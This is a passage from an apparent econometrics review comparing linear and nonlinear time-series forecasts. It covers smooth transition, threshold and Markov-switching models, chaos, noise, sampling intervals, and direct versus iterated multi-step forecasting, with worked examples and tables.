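Both of these studies applied nonlinear models to every series, whether or not there was evidence of nonlinearity. Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros (2005), in *Linear models, smooth transition autoregressions and neural networks*, argue that nonlinear models need more careful specification. They forecast 47 monthly series from the G7 countries, including industrial production, unemployment, trade, inflation and interest rates, at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Once a year they tested each series for linearity and respecified its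 model, using a nonlinear model only if the test rejected linearity.

If the two regimes of a threshold model have the same coefficients, moving the threshold changes nothing, so the data contain no information about where it is. The estimation procedure will still return a threshold, chosen to fit the noise. Teräsvirta (2017), in *Nonlinear models in macroeconometrics*, gives this as a reason to test linearity before fitting threshold and smooth transition models to several series jointly, and it applies equally to a single series.

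With this procedure, the smooth transition model was the most accurate overall, ahead of the linear autoregression and the neural network. It did well on unemployment, as in Marcellino's study, although other models were clearly better for some series. It also beat several smooth transition models whose form Teräsvirta and colleagues had fixed in advance. Since all of these models forecast the same series, the careful specification must have helped.

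The result is a problem for the sceptics' strongest claim, that modelling nonlinearity never helps, because using a smooth transition model after a test rejected linearity improved the forecasts. But when the test did not reject linearity, the winning "smooth transition" forecasts came from a linear model. The result therefore supports using the test to choose between the two kinds of model, and a forecaster who fitted a smooth transition model to every series could not expect the same success.

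Later work has not settled the matter. Kock and Teräsvirta describe a 2009 study by Kock of 47 series from the G7 and Scandinavian countries, in which combined nonlinear forecasts were more accurate on average than linear autoregressions. They add that a second study by Marcellino, from 2004, supported combinations less consistently. Teräsvirta (2006) surveys the large comparisons in *Forecasting economic variables with nonlinear models* and concludes that no dominant model has emerged, linear or nonlinear.

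### Forecasting just after a change of level

A linear model can even beat a nonlinear model of the correct form at some horizons. Lundbergh and Teräsvirta (2002) demonstrated this with an experiment that Kock and Teräsvirta describe in detail. They generated a million values from a smooth transition model:

$$y_t = -0.19 + \frac{0.38}{1+e^{-10y_{t-1}}} + 0.9\,y_{t-1} + 0.4\,\varepsilon_t$$

When the series is well below zero, the fraction is close to 0 and the equation is a linear autoregression with a mean of $-0.19/(1-0.9) = -1.9$. When it is well above zero, the fraction is close to 0.38 and the mean is 1.9. Within either regime, the series typically deviates from that regime's mean by about 0.9, so it seldom crosses into the other.

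Lundbergh and Teräsvirta found 6,282 moments when the weight on the second regime changed by more than 0.2 in a single step, which happens only as the series passes close to zero. For each one, they fitted a smooth transition model to the 1,000 values ending at that moment and forecast up to 20 steps ahead. For comparison, they fitted a linear autoregression to the changes in the series rather than to its level, because standard tests usually could not rule out that the level was a random walk.

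Lundbergh and Teräsvirta found that the smooth transition model forecast better than the linear model when its coefficients were known. When they had to estimate the coefficients, it forecast better for the first 13 steps but not after that. This was even though the model had the correct form, every forecast began when the nonlinearity should matter most, and the sample was equivalent to 83 years of monthly data.

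Kock and Teräsvirta explain the linear model's success with an argument from Clements and Hendry about breaks in the level of a series. Suppose a series has stayed around −1.9 for the whole record and then jumps to 1.9. A linear autoregression for the level, fitted to that record, has a mean of −1.9 and a slope of 0.9. Starting from 1.9, its forecasts move back toward the old mean, reaching 0.34 five steps ahead and −0.58 ten steps ahead.

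An autoregression fitted to the changes in the series does not pull its forecasts back to a fixed level. With the same record, its slope would be about −0.05, so after the jump it would forecast a small fall and then almost no movement, with the forecast settling at about 1.7. The forecasts would therefore adjust to the new level in one step, without any information about regimes.

Differencing makes forecasts less accurate in quiet periods, because the differenced model leaves out the pull towards the local mean. If the series stays in one regime, the ten-step-ahead MSFE of a no-change forecast is 48% larger than that of the correct autoregression. Differencing therefore helps most when the level has recently shifted, as it had when the experiment's forecasts began.

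The smooth transition model probably lost its lead because its coefficients were hard to estimate. A stretch of 1,000 values contains only about six of the large changes on average, which gives little information about where the transition lies. Small errors in the constant also build up. With a slope of 0.9, an error of 0.02 moves the local mean by 0.2.

The experiment undermines the belief that nonlinear models become more useful as the horizon grows. But the nonlinear model forecast better for the first 13 steps, so the result better supports an early nonlinear advantage than the claim that a linear model does equally well at every horizon.

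### Why detected nonlinearity may not improve forecasts

Researchers often find that a linearity test rejects the linear model but the nonlinear replacement forecasts no better. Diebold and Nason offered several explanations in their 1990 work on predicting exchange rates. One, as Clements, Franses and Swanson summarize it, is that outliers or a structural break may have caused the rejection. A one-off change in the level of a series can look like nonlinearity, but modelling it as a recurring pattern will not help predict the next change.

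The conditional mean may also be nonlinear but too close to a straight line for the difference to matter. With enough data, a test can detect nonlinearity so slight that modelling it would not noticeably improve the forecast. The nonlinearity may also be in the variance alone, as with the weekly oil prices, in which case modelling it barely changes the forecast.

Finally, the nonlinearity may be large, but the forecaster may have chosen the wrong model for it. Clements, Franses and Swanson use the effect of oil prices on US output to show how hard the choice can be. Economists were still refining the form of that relationship after two decades of work. Hamilton proposed a linear relationship in 1983. Mork argued in 1989 that price rises reduce growth while price falls have no effect. In 1996 Hooker found that the linear relationship had broken down from 1973 onwards, and he cast doubt on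 Mork's version as well. Hamilton then proposed that a price rise matters only if it takes the price above its high of the previous year.

Sometimes a model can have distinct regimes and still give almost exactly the same forecasts as a linear one. Clements, Franses and Swanson take an example from Clements and Krolzig (1998), who fitted a Markov-switching model to US output growth. In this model, the forecast $h$ quarters ahead is

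$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \mu + \phi^h(y_T - \mu) + (\mu_2 - \mu_1)(\lambda^h - \phi^h)\,z_T$$

Here $\mu$ is average growth, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are average growth in expansions and recessions, and $\phi$ is the autoregressive slope. The term $z_T$ is the estimated probability that the economy is now in recession, minus the long-run probability of recession. The persistence of the regimes, $\lambda$, is the probability that an expansion continues plus the probability that a recession continues, minus 1. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.75, $\lambda$ is 0.65.

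The first two terms are an ordinary linear forecast. The last term is the regimes' entire contribution, and it is zero if $\lambda = \phi$. Clements and Krolzig estimated $\lambda$ at 0.65 and the equivalent of $\phi$ at 0.64. The table gives the factor $\lambda^h - \phi^h$ for their estimates and, for contrast, for a series with a slope of 0.3.

| Quarters ahead | Slope 0.64 | Slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
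| 1 | 0.010 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.248 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.170 |

If growth in the two regimes differs by one percentage point, knowing the regime changes the forecast by at most 0.013 points at any horizon. Even if the regimes are real, a departure from average growth fades at almost the same rate whether it comes from a regime or an ordinary shock, so a linear model can approximate both with a single rate. If the slope were 0.3, the regimes would last longer than the effects of ordinary shocks, and knowing the current regime would improve forecasts up to about a year ahead.

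### Overfitting and the cost of extra coefficients

A nonlinear model can fit past data better simply because there are so many to choose from. Forecasters usually guard against overfitting with a criterion such as Akaike's, which adds a penalty for each coefficient. Liu, in *Out-of-sample forecasts and nonlinear model selection*, points out that this penalty does not account for a search across functional forms. A researcher who tries threshold, exponential and other models, each in several versions, will probably find one that happens to fit. Tests offer limited guidance because the same data may support two different kinds of nonlinearity.

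Liu simulated short series to see which models the usual methods would select. When the true process was linear, methods based on fit to past data typically selected a nonlinear model, while methods that compared forecasts of later data tended to select the linear one. When the true process was a threshold model, some kind of threshold model usually did best, but for certain coefficients the linear model had the smallest forecast error.

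Forecast comparisons are therefore a good protection against finding nonlinearity that isn't there. But a linear win shows only that the linear model forecasts better with the data available, and the series may still be nonlinear. On his University of Alabama page, the economist Walter Enders describes a test meant to help forecasters decide whether a smooth transition model is worth using. It extends a standard test for such models to forecasts several steps ahead.

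A rough calculation shows how much data a nonlinear model needs. Estimating $k$ extra coefficients from $T$ observations adds about $k\sigma^2/T$ to the one-step MSFE, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shocks. Modelling the nonlinearity removes the average squared misfit of the linear model, $E\delta^2$. The nonlinear model therefore forecasts better only if

$$E\delta^2 > \frac{k\sigma^2}{T}$$

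A two-regime threshold model with two lags has three more coefficients than a linear AR(2), plus the threshold itself, so $k$ is at least 4. The next table uses $k = 4$, which favors the threshold model because searching for a threshold usually adds more estimation error than estimating an ordinary coefficient.

| Typical misfit, in standard deviations of the shock | Reduction in MSFE with known coefficients | Observations needed to break even |
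|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 400 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 100 |
| 0.3 | 8% | 44 |

If a linear model's typical misfit is a tenth of a standard deviation, a forecaster would need a century of quarterly data for a nonlinear model to match its accuracy. Eleven years would be enough if the misfit were three times as large. This calculation applies to forecasts one step ahead. At longer horizons, the possible gain from a nonlinear model and the error from estimating it usually both shrink.

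### Nearly linear, or too hard to estimate

The sceptics' case combines two claims. One is that most series are close to linear, so $E\delta^2$ is tiny and even a forecaster who knew the true model would gain little. The other is that the nonlinearity is large enough to matter, but the estimation error $k\sigma^2/T$ is larger still. If either is true, a linear autoregression will do well in practice. Longer records, combined forecasts or models trained on many series at once might improve on it if estimation is the obstacle, but they would help little if the series are nearly linear.

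Simulations can separate the two claims by comparing a nonlinear model with known coefficients to the same model with estimated ones. In two cases, the nonlinear model lost its advantage because of estimation. In the experiment with the two local means, it forecast better than the linear model only when its coefficients were known. The GNP model described earlier gained 17% at one quarter with known coefficients, but with estimated ones it forecast worse than a linear model at every horizon.

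However, this evidence depends on the simulated series being as nonlinear as real ones. Lundbergh and Teräsvirta chose their equation to produce rare jumps. The GNP simulation used a published threshold model, and if Liu is right about overfitting, such models tend to exaggerate the differences between regimes. The true gain from knowing the coefficients could then be much smaller than 17%. Clements and Krolzig's model of US output suggests it may be close to zero, though a different nonlinear model of the same series could imply a larger gain.

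Stock and Watson's combined forecasts are better evidence for the estimation claim, because they come from real series. One month ahead, combining all the nonlinear forecasts did better than combining all the linear ones, which should not have happened if the series were almost exactly linear. For most individual series, though, the gain was too small or too unstable for a single model to exploit. Unemployment seems to be an exception, because smooth transition models forecast it well in both Marcellino's study and that of Teräsvirta and colleagues, even though Marcellino began forecasting with only twelve years of monthly data.

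## Which kinds of series make a linear forecast fail, and when

Supporters of the three positions disagree partly because they have studied different kinds of series. A linear forecast can fail at the first step, fail only later, or hardly fail at all, depending on how noisy the series is, how long its regimes last, and whether small differences in the starting value shrink or grow. According to the textbook chapter *Linear and Nonlinear Time Series*, linear models suit systems simple enough to follow linear equations and systems so random that only linear dependence is left, while nonlinearity matters for systems between these extremes.

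### Noisy series with short regimes

Growth in national output is close to the random extreme. Suppose quarterly growth is the current regime's average plus an independent shock, and the two regimes' averages are one standard deviation of the shock apart. Suppose also that, as before, an expansion continues into the next quarter with probability 0.9 and a recession with probability 0.75. Forecasts made in an expansion and in a recession then differ by 0.65 standard deviations one quarter ahead, 0.42 two quarters ahead and 0.18 four quarters ahead.

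Knowing the current regime for certain would lower the MSFE by only 7% at one quarter, 3% at two and 0.5% at four, compared with always forecasting average growth. A linear autoregression gets part of this gain by using recent growth, so its disadvantage relative to a forecast that knows the regime is even smaller.

On such a series, the gap in accuracy between linear and nonlinear forecasts is small at first and disappears within a year, much as in the GNP simulations, where the threshold model's lead ended after two quarters. Sceptics who study growth rates can easily find no difference at any horizon.

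### Lasting cycles

A stationary linear autoregression can produce cycles, but its forecasts of them die out. Moran's model of the lynx is an example. Tong gives its equation as

$$X_t = 1.4101\,X_{t-1} - 0.7734\,X_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $X_t$ is the logarithm of the year's catch minus a constant. The model's forecasts swing up and down every 9.8 years, which is close to the real cycle. But each swing is only 28% as large as the one before, so after two cycles the forecast is almost flat. The real cycle continued through more than a century of records. In a linear model, random shocks have to keep the cycle going, and a forecaster's best guess for future shocks is zero.

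Some nonlinear rules produce a limit cycle, a repeating pattern that continues without any shocks. The series approaches this cycle from a range of starting values and returns to it after a disturbance. Tong points out that a stable linear equation without shocks always settles at a constant, whereas two such equations joined at a threshold can cycle forever. Tong and Lim (1980) presented threshold models to describe such series in *Threshold autoregression, limit cycles and cyclical data*.

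The following threshold model has a limit cycle:

$$y_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,y_t + e_{t+1} & \text{if } y_t \le 0 \\ -1 + 0.5\,y_t + e_{t+1} & \text{if } y_t > 0 \end{cases}$$

The shock $e$ is equally likely to take any value between −0.3 and 0.3. Without shocks, the first equation on its own would settle at 2 and the second at −2. Each of these values lies across the threshold from the region where its equation applies, so the series always switches equations before reaching it. The skeleton ends up alternating between 2/3 and −2/3. The shocks change the size of each value, but they are too small to stop the sign from alternating.

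An AR(1) fitted to a long record of this series has a slope of −0.88. It forecasts the alternation correctly but shrinks the forecast by 12% at every step, so after ten steps only 27% of the latest value is left. The table compares its MSFE with that of an AR(2) and the true model.

| Steps ahead | AR(1) | AR(2) | True model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.052 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.047 | 0.038 |
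| 5 | 0.156 | 0.053 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.282 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.424 | 0.091 | 0.040 |

The AR(1) has nearly four times the true model's MSFE at one step and seven times at ten steps, but it does better at two steps than at one. In this series, an unusually large value tends to be followed by an unusually small one of the opposite sign, but the AR(1) forecasts another large one. That mistake largely fades by the second step, after which most of the AR(1)'s excess error comes from the shrinking of its forecast.

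As the horizon grows, the AR(1)'s MSFE rises towards the variance of the series, 0.484, while the true model's stays at 0.040, so the gap between them never closes. The true model's error stays low because the series returns to its cycle after each shock, and the shock's effect fades. Today's sign is therefore enough to predict the sign even a thousand steps ahead.

However, most of this failure comes from giving the linear model only one lag. Adding a second lag cuts the ten-step MSFE from 0.282 to 0.062. A seasonal term does even better. A linear autoregression with a slope of 0.5 and a constant that alternates between 1 and −1 in time with the series is identical to the true model, so it forecasts just as well as the true model at every horizon.

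The seasonal model works only while the timing stays regular. If the shocks could exceed one third in size, the series would occasionally keep the same sign for two steps in a row. The alternating constant would then have the wrong sign, and the next forecast would be off by 2 on average. A threshold model would adjust at once because it determines the regime from the latest value instead of the calendar. Lynx and sunspot cycles vary in length, so threshold models have some advantage over a fixed seasonal pattern. This irregularity also makes distant peaks hard to date, and in Clements and Smith's simulations the threshold model's lead on both series shrank over ten to twenty years.

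### Chaos

A chaotic series also follows a fixed nonlinear rule without any shocks, but small differences in its starting value grow. For the logistic map, $x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$, a linear model fails at the first step because its best forecast is always the mean, however many lags it has.

A nonlinear model can learn the rule from the data. Lapedes and Farber (1987), in *Nonlinear Signal Processing Using Neural Networks*, trained a network with five hidden units on 1,000 pairs of successive values from the logistic map. Its one-step forecasts of 500 further values had an RMSFE of 0.00014 standard deviations of the series, compared with one standard deviation for the best linear forecast.

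This accuracy lasts only a few steps unless the forecaster knows the starting value extremely precisely. Starting from 0.300 and 0.301, the logistic map gives 0.840 and 0.842 after one step, 0.088 and 0.069 after five, and 0.043 and 0.620 after ten.

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast such differences grow. Nychka, Ellner and colleagues (1992), in *Finding Chaos in Noisy Systems*, treat it as an important parameter of a dynamical system. For a rule $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$ it is the long-run average

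$$\lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\ln|f'(x_t)|$$

where $f'$ is the slope of the rule. A small difference grows on average by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ per step. The slope of the logistic map is $4-8x$, so a difference nearly quadruples when $x$ is close to 0 or 1 and shrinks when $x$ is close to 0.5. The exponent is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which means that differences double on average. An initial error of 0.001 reaches the width of the whole range after about ten steps, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024.

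The next table gives the RMSFE when the typical error in the starting value is 0.001. The second column is for forecasts made by applying the exact rule to the measured value. The third is for forecasts made by averaging the rule's results over the starting values that could have produced the measurement, which gives the conditional mean.

| Steps ahead | Rule applied to the measured value | Conditional mean | Linear forecast |
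|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.354 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.354 |
| 8 | 0.240 | 0.226 | 0.354 |
| 9 | 0.403 | 0.331 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 0.496 | 0.354 | 0.354 |

The linear forecast is very inaccurate at first but as good as any other by step ten. By step nine it is more accurate than a forecast that applies the exact rule to a slightly wrong starting value. Once the exact-rule forecast no longer tracks the series, it is in effect a random draw from the range of possible values, and its MSFE is twice that of forecasting the mean. Making the starting error ten times smaller delays this loss of accuracy by only about 3.3 steps.

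Chaos is therefore an extreme case of the pattern in which nonlinear models forecast better at first and then lose their advantage. The alternating series is just as nonlinear, but differences between starting values with the same sign halve at each step because both of its equations have a slope of 0.5. Its exponent is $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69.

Some chaotic series have nonzero autocorrelations. The doubling map, another example in *Linear and Nonlinear Time Series*, doubles the current value and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. Its autocorrelation at lag $h$ is $0.5^h$. The best linear forecast therefore has an MSFE 25% below the variance at one step ahead, but only 6% below it at two. A forecaster who knew the rule and the exact starting value would make no error.

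The doubling map run backwards in time is an ordinary AR(1). Each value equals half of the one that follows it in the original order, plus an independent shock of either 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, so no forecast has a smaller MSFE than the linear one. Tong discusses a similar example, in which a linear autoregression becomes a noise-free chaotic threshold model when time is reversed. The two directions have identical autocorrelations, so autocorrelations alone cannot show whether a nonlinear model would help.

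### Forecasting chaotic data

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the rule, and past data can help because a chaotic series keeps returning close to earlier states. Farmer and Sidorowich (1987), in *Predicting chaotic time series*, described each state by several past values and fitted a local approximation to the rule. Like Golan and Perloff's method for unemployment, theirs bases the forecast on what followed similar past stretches.

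Farmer and Sidorowich applied the method to simulated series and to laboratory data on fluid flow. *Chaotic time series Part II* (Lillekjendlie, Kugiumtzis and Christophersen, 1994) reproduces their results for convection in a mixture of two helium isotopes. Local linear models with 4, 6 and 15 lags clearly outperformed a single linear autoregression with 15 lags. The local models are also linear, so the improvement comes from letting the coefficients depend on the state.

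Lapedes and Farber forecast a chaotic series from 6 to 100 time units ahead. The series came from the Mackey–Glass equation, in which the rate of change depends on the value some time earlier. At long horizons, their neural network was orders of magnitude more accurate than a linear model, even though the network had only 500 training points and the linear model had 2,000. The nonlinear advantage on this series lasted well beyond the first few steps. But the data were simulated without noise, and few real series are nearly as clean.

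In 1990 Sugihara and May forecast measles cases, chickenpox cases and plankton numbers from a weighted average of what had followed similar past states. Such forecasts can help identify chaos, because their accuracy falls quickly as the horizon grows if the series is chaotic, but stays about the same if the series is a regular cycle with measurement noise.

Forecasts of an ordinary AR(1) also get worse with the horizon, so falling accuracy doesn't prove that a series is chaotic. Tsonis and Elsner (1992), in *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences*, acknowledge this problem for autocorrelated noise and propose examining how the prediction error grows with time. If a nonlinear model forecasts well at short horizons and poorly at longer ones, the series could be either chaotic or linear with noise. The model's accuracy is evidence of nonlinearity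 only if it beats a linear model at the short horizons.

### How noise shortens the nonlinear lead

Noise can remove most of a nonlinear forecast's advantage over a linear one, even when the underlying rule is strongly nonlinear. Suppose the typical error in measuring the logistic map is 0.1, or 28% of the map's standard deviation. The best nonlinear forecast from the latest measurement alone then has a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) 73% below the linear forecast's at one step, 28% below it at two and less than 1% below it at three. With a measurement error of 0.001, the nonlinear forecast is still much more accurate than the linear one at eight steps.

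These figures assume that the forecaster knows the rule. Noise also makes the rule harder to estimate. A local model uses only a small part of the record, so it has fewer observations for averaging out the noise than a linear autoregression, which uses the whole record. *Locally linear prediction* recommends local linear fits when a smooth deterministic rule describes the data to a good approximation, for example within 5%.

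Casdagli tested this trade-off on simulated, laboratory and real-world series. He varied the share of the record used for each forecast, from the single closest match up to all of the data, which gives an ordinary linear autoregression. Lillekjendlie and colleagues conclude from his results that the ordinary autoregression tends to do better when the series is noisy or the system's state has many dimensions. Otherwise the local models are more accurate. With many dimensions, close matches to the current state become rare, so even a long record may contain too few.

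### How the sampling interval changes the horizon

The number of steps before a linear forecast fails also depends on how often someone records the series. A smooth system changes little between closely spaced observations, and over such a short interval its path is nearly straight. If $x(t)$ is the value at time $t$ and $\Delta$ is the interval, extending the line through the last two values gives

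$$\hat{x}(t+\Delta) = 2x(t) - x(t-\Delta)$$

One observation ahead, the error of this forecast is roughly $\Delta^2$ times the acceleration of the series, where $\Delta$ is the interval between observations. With an acceleration of 1 unit per second squared, that error is about 0.01 if the interval is a tenth of a second and 0.0001 if it is a hundredth. One second ahead, the error is about half a unit in both cases if the acceleration stays the same. Sampling more often therefore greatly reduces the one-step error but barely improves the forecast at a fixed time ahead.

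If forecast errors in a smooth chaotic system double every second and a sensor records 100 values per second, the errors grow by only 0.7% from one value to the next. A linear model may forecast the first several values very well and still fail a few seconds ahead. A no-change forecast would also look good at first, so high accuracy one observation ahead is weak evidence that the linear model has captured the system's dynamics.

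Random shocks strengthen this effect, because their typical size shrinks only with the square root of the interval, while the misfit shrinks in proportion to the interval. Suppose a linear model misses a pull of 1 unit per year, and the shocks over a year have a standard deviation of 2 units. The squared misfit is 25% of the shock variance in annual data, 2% in monthly data and 0.07% in daily data. If the pull keeps its direction, the twelve monthly misfits add up to 1 unit by the end of the year, and the square of that total is again 25% of the variance of the year's shocks.

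Recording more often also does little to help a forecaster estimate the nonlinearity, because the length of the record in years matters more than the number of observations. In the earlier break-even condition, $E\delta^2 > k\sigma^2/T$, going from annual to monthly data divides the squared misfit by 144. It also divides the shock variance by 12 and multiplies the number of observations by 12, so both sides shrink by a factor of 144.

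Very short intervals also cause practical problems. *Linear and Nonlinear Time Series* notes that a plot of each value against a slightly earlier one stays close to the diagonal, where noise or limited measurement precision can hide the shape of the rule. Lapedes and Farber warn that closely spaced samples are more correlated and so contain less information.

Forecasters can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same smooth system. A linear model forecasts well for many steps before failing when the samples are closely spaced, but it may fail at the first step when they are far apart. The table compares linear models with a suitable nonlinear model on different kinds of series.

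| Type of series | Near horizons | Far horizons | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, with short regimes | Slightly worse | About equal | Shocks are large and the regime soon changes |
| Lasting cycle, too few lags | Worse | Much worse | The cycle in the forecast fades but the real one continues |
| Lasting cycle, more lags or a seasonal term | Nearly as good | Nearly as good if the timing is regular | A linear model can repeat a fixed pattern |
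| Chaos, coarse sampling | Much worse | About equal | Autocorrelations are weak or zero, and small starting errors grow |
| Smooth chaos, fine sampling | Nearly as good | Worse, then about equal | The path is nearly straight between observations |
| Saturating growth | Nearly as good | Much worse if the nonlinear model includes the ceiling | Early data barely show the ceiling |
| Rare level shifts | Worse just after a shift | Often as good if fitted to changes | There are too few shifts to estimate a nonlinear model well |
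| Band-type reversion | About equal near equilibrium | Worse mainly after a large departure | The pull is weak inside the band and strong outside it |

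## Whether the fault lies in linearity or in repeating a one-step model

A linear forecast can fail at a long horizon for reasons other than linearity. The model may have too few lags, or the forecaster may have fitted a misspecified model to one-step errors and then iterated it. The forecaster can address these faults with linear methods, by adding lags or fitting a separate linear model for the horizon of interest. If that restores most of the lost accuracy, the failure is weak evidence for a nonlinear model.

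### A series with two hidden levels

Suppose that a series has a hidden level $S_t$ of either 1 or −1. At each step the level stays put with probability 0.95 and otherwise switches. The forecaster observes the level plus independent normal noise of variance 1:

$$y_t = S_t + e_t$$

This series is nonlinear in the mean. The expected next value cannot exceed 0.9, no matter how many high values came just before it, whereas a linear forecast keeps rising with the observations.

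The variance of $y_t$ is 2, half from the level and half from the noise. Levels $h$ steps apart have a correlation of $0.9^h$, so the autocorrelation of the series is $0.5 \times 0.9^h$. A least-squares AR(1) therefore has a slope of 0.45, and iterating it implies an autocorrelation of $0.45^h$. At four steps, the true autocorrelation is 0.328, but the iterated model implies 0.041.

The slope of 0.45 is the product of 0.5, which discounts for noise in the latest observation, and 0.9, which accounts for the chance that the level switches. The noise discount should apply only once, however far ahead the forecast is. Iterating the model applies it again at every step, so the forecast shrinks by 55% per step while the expected level shrinks by only 10%.

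A forecast of $a\,y_t$ has an MSFE of $2 - 2a(0.9^h) + 2a^2$. For the iterated AR(1) at four steps, $a$ is 0.041 and the MSFE is 1.950, barely better than the 2 from always forecasting the mean. A direct forecast, which regresses the value four steps ahead on the latest value, has $a = 0.328$ and an MSFE of 1.785.

A better linear model reduces the error further. An autoregressive moving-average model, or ARMA, adds a weighted sum of past shocks to an autoregression. An ARMA(1,1) has one lag and one past shock, and this one has exactly the same autocorrelations as the two-level series:

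$$y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} + u_t - 0.627\,u_{t-1}$$

Here $u_t$ is the error of the model's one-step forecast. To find the weight $\theta$ on the past shock, note that $y_t - 0.9y_{t-1}$ has a variance of 2 and a covariance of −0.9 with its own previous value. The weight must therefore satisfy $\theta/(1+\theta^2) = 0.45$, which gives 0.627. The variance of $u_t$ is $0.9/\theta = 1.436$, and this is also the one-step MSFE. At four steps the MSFE is

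$$1.436\,(1 + 0.273^2 + 0.246^2 + 0.221^2) = 1.700$$

where 0.273 is $0.9 - 0.627$ and each later term is 0.9 times the one before. In effect, the model forecasts from a weighted sum of past observations, with weights of 0.273, 0.171, 0.107 and so on, which averages out much of the noise.

The table compares these forecasts, assuming the forecaster has enough data to estimate every coefficient exactly. For the best forecast from past observations, the forecaster updates the odds of the two levels after each new value.

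| Forecast | MSFE, 1 step | MSFE, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always the mean | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Iterated AR(1) | 1.595 | 1.950 |
| Direct, one lag | 1.595 | 1.785 |
| Iterated AR(2) | 1.492 | 1.798 |
| Iterated AR(4) | 1.444 | 1.716 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 1.436 | 1.700 |
| Best forecast from past observations | 1.352 | 1.656 |
| Current level known | 1.190 | 1.570 |

At four steps, the iterated AR(1)'s MSFE is 0.29 above the best forecast's, compared with only 0.04 for the ARMA model. A better linear model therefore removes about 85% of the AR(1)'s excess error. An AR(4) does nearly as well as the ARMA model, even though it is still iterated.

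The rest of the excess comes from restricting the forecast to a linear one, and it is larger at one step (0.08) than at four (0.04). Someone who compared only the AR(1) with the best forecast would see an excess that grows slightly with the horizon and might blame the growth on nonlinearity.

Iteration also explains much of the gap between the linear forecast and the conditional mean in the earlier two-regime series, where the misfits added up over about ten steps. At that horizon, the average squared gap was 1.18 for the iterated AR(1) and would be 0.32 for a direct linear forecast from the same single value.

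### Robustness against estimation noise

Green and colleagues show that for linear models with two lags, any direct two-step forecast is also the iterated forecast of some one-step model. The two methods can therefore produce the same forecasts, and they differ because least squares chooses different coefficients. In the two-level example, an AR(1) with a slope of 0.757 would match the direct forecast at four steps. But its one-step MSFE would be 1.783 instead of 1.595, so a forecaster who minimizes one-step errors would not choose it. *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* (2025) cites a similar argument by McElroy, who traces the differences between direct and iterated forecasts mainly to the fitting method and how the model is wrong.

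In *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare both methods with a compromise, a one-step model whose coefficients minimize the errors of its iterated forecasts over several steps. For linear systems, they prove that the ranking depends on what the forecaster observes. If the forecaster observes the whole state without noise, all three methods approach the same forecast as the record grows, and the ordinary iterated model has the least estimation error. If the forecaster observes only part of the state, or observes it with noise, and still treats the latest observation as sufficient, the direct forecast has the smallest error in a long record and the iterated one the largest. The compromise ranks between them in both cases. The two-level series is observed with noise, as in the second case.

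Their formulas show what robustness costs when the model is right. Suppose that the true process is an AR(1) with mean zero, slope $\phi$ and shock variance $\sigma^2$, and the forecaster has $n$ observations. In a long record, estimating the slope adds approximately these amounts to the MSFE at horizon $h$:

$$\text{iterated: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,h^2\phi^{2h-2} \qquad\qquad \text{direct: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}(2k+1)\,\phi^{2k}$$

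With a slope of 0.5 and a horizon of four steps, estimation adds $0.25\sigma^2/n$ to the iterated forecast's mean squared error and $2.17\sigma^2/n$ to the direct forecast's, nearly nine times as much. With a slope of 0.9 the figures are $8.5\sigma^2/n$ and $10.4\sigma^2/n$, and the difference disappears as the slope approaches 1. With 100 observations and a slope of 0.5, the direct method's extra error is about 2% of the shock variance. Its gain of 0.165 in the two-level example would easily outweigh an extra error of that size.

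Iterating the wrong model can also make a forecast decay too slowly. In another example from Somalwar and colleagues, the system has two components that each decay by 10% per step, and the first feeds into the second. The forecaster observes only the second, with noise. The fitted one-step slope approaches 0.99, so the iterated forecast shrinks by only 1% per step.

Sometimes the direct method needs fewer lags. Ing, Lin and Yu (2009), in *Toward optimal multistep forecasts in non-stationary autoregressions*, give the example

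$$x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t - 0.81x_{t-1} + 0.91x_{t-2} + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Substituting for $x_t$ makes the terms in $x_{t-1}$ cancel, so the best three-step forecast depends on only two past values. They show that the iterated forecast is more efficient when both methods use the same number of lags and that number is sufficient. If the direct model can use fewer lags, either method may be more efficient at three or more steps, depending on the coefficients. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, conclude more generally that iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, where estimation error matters most, and that direct forecasts may do better when the model has the wrong dynamics.

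### Neither method supplies a missing curve

Iterating a one-step linear model gives a linear forecast at every horizon, and so does fitting a separate linear model for each horizon. If the conditional mean is curved, both methods miss the curve. For the logistic map, the iterated and direct linear forecasts both equal the mean of the series.

In the two-level series, replacing the line with a curve improves the forecast less. The best forecast from the latest value alone is $0.9^h\tanh(y_t)$, an S-shaped function that levels off at $\pm 0.9^h$. Its MSFE is 1.554 at one step and 1.763 at four, compared with 1.595 and 1.785 for the direct linear forecast. Adding a second lag to an ordinary linear model improves the one-step forecast by more than twice as much as the curve does.

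A linear model can capture a nonlinear relationship if the forecaster supplies the nonlinear term as an input. Somalwar and colleagues simulated a system with two variables, $p$ and $q$, in which the next value of $q$ depends on the square of $p$. When the forecaster observed $p$, $q$ and $p^2$ without noise, the iterated linear model had the smallest error for horizons between 5 and 25 steps. The direct model had the smallest error when the forecaster observed only noisy values of $q$. These results match the rankings for linear systems, but there is no proof yet that those rankings hold for nonlinear systems in general.

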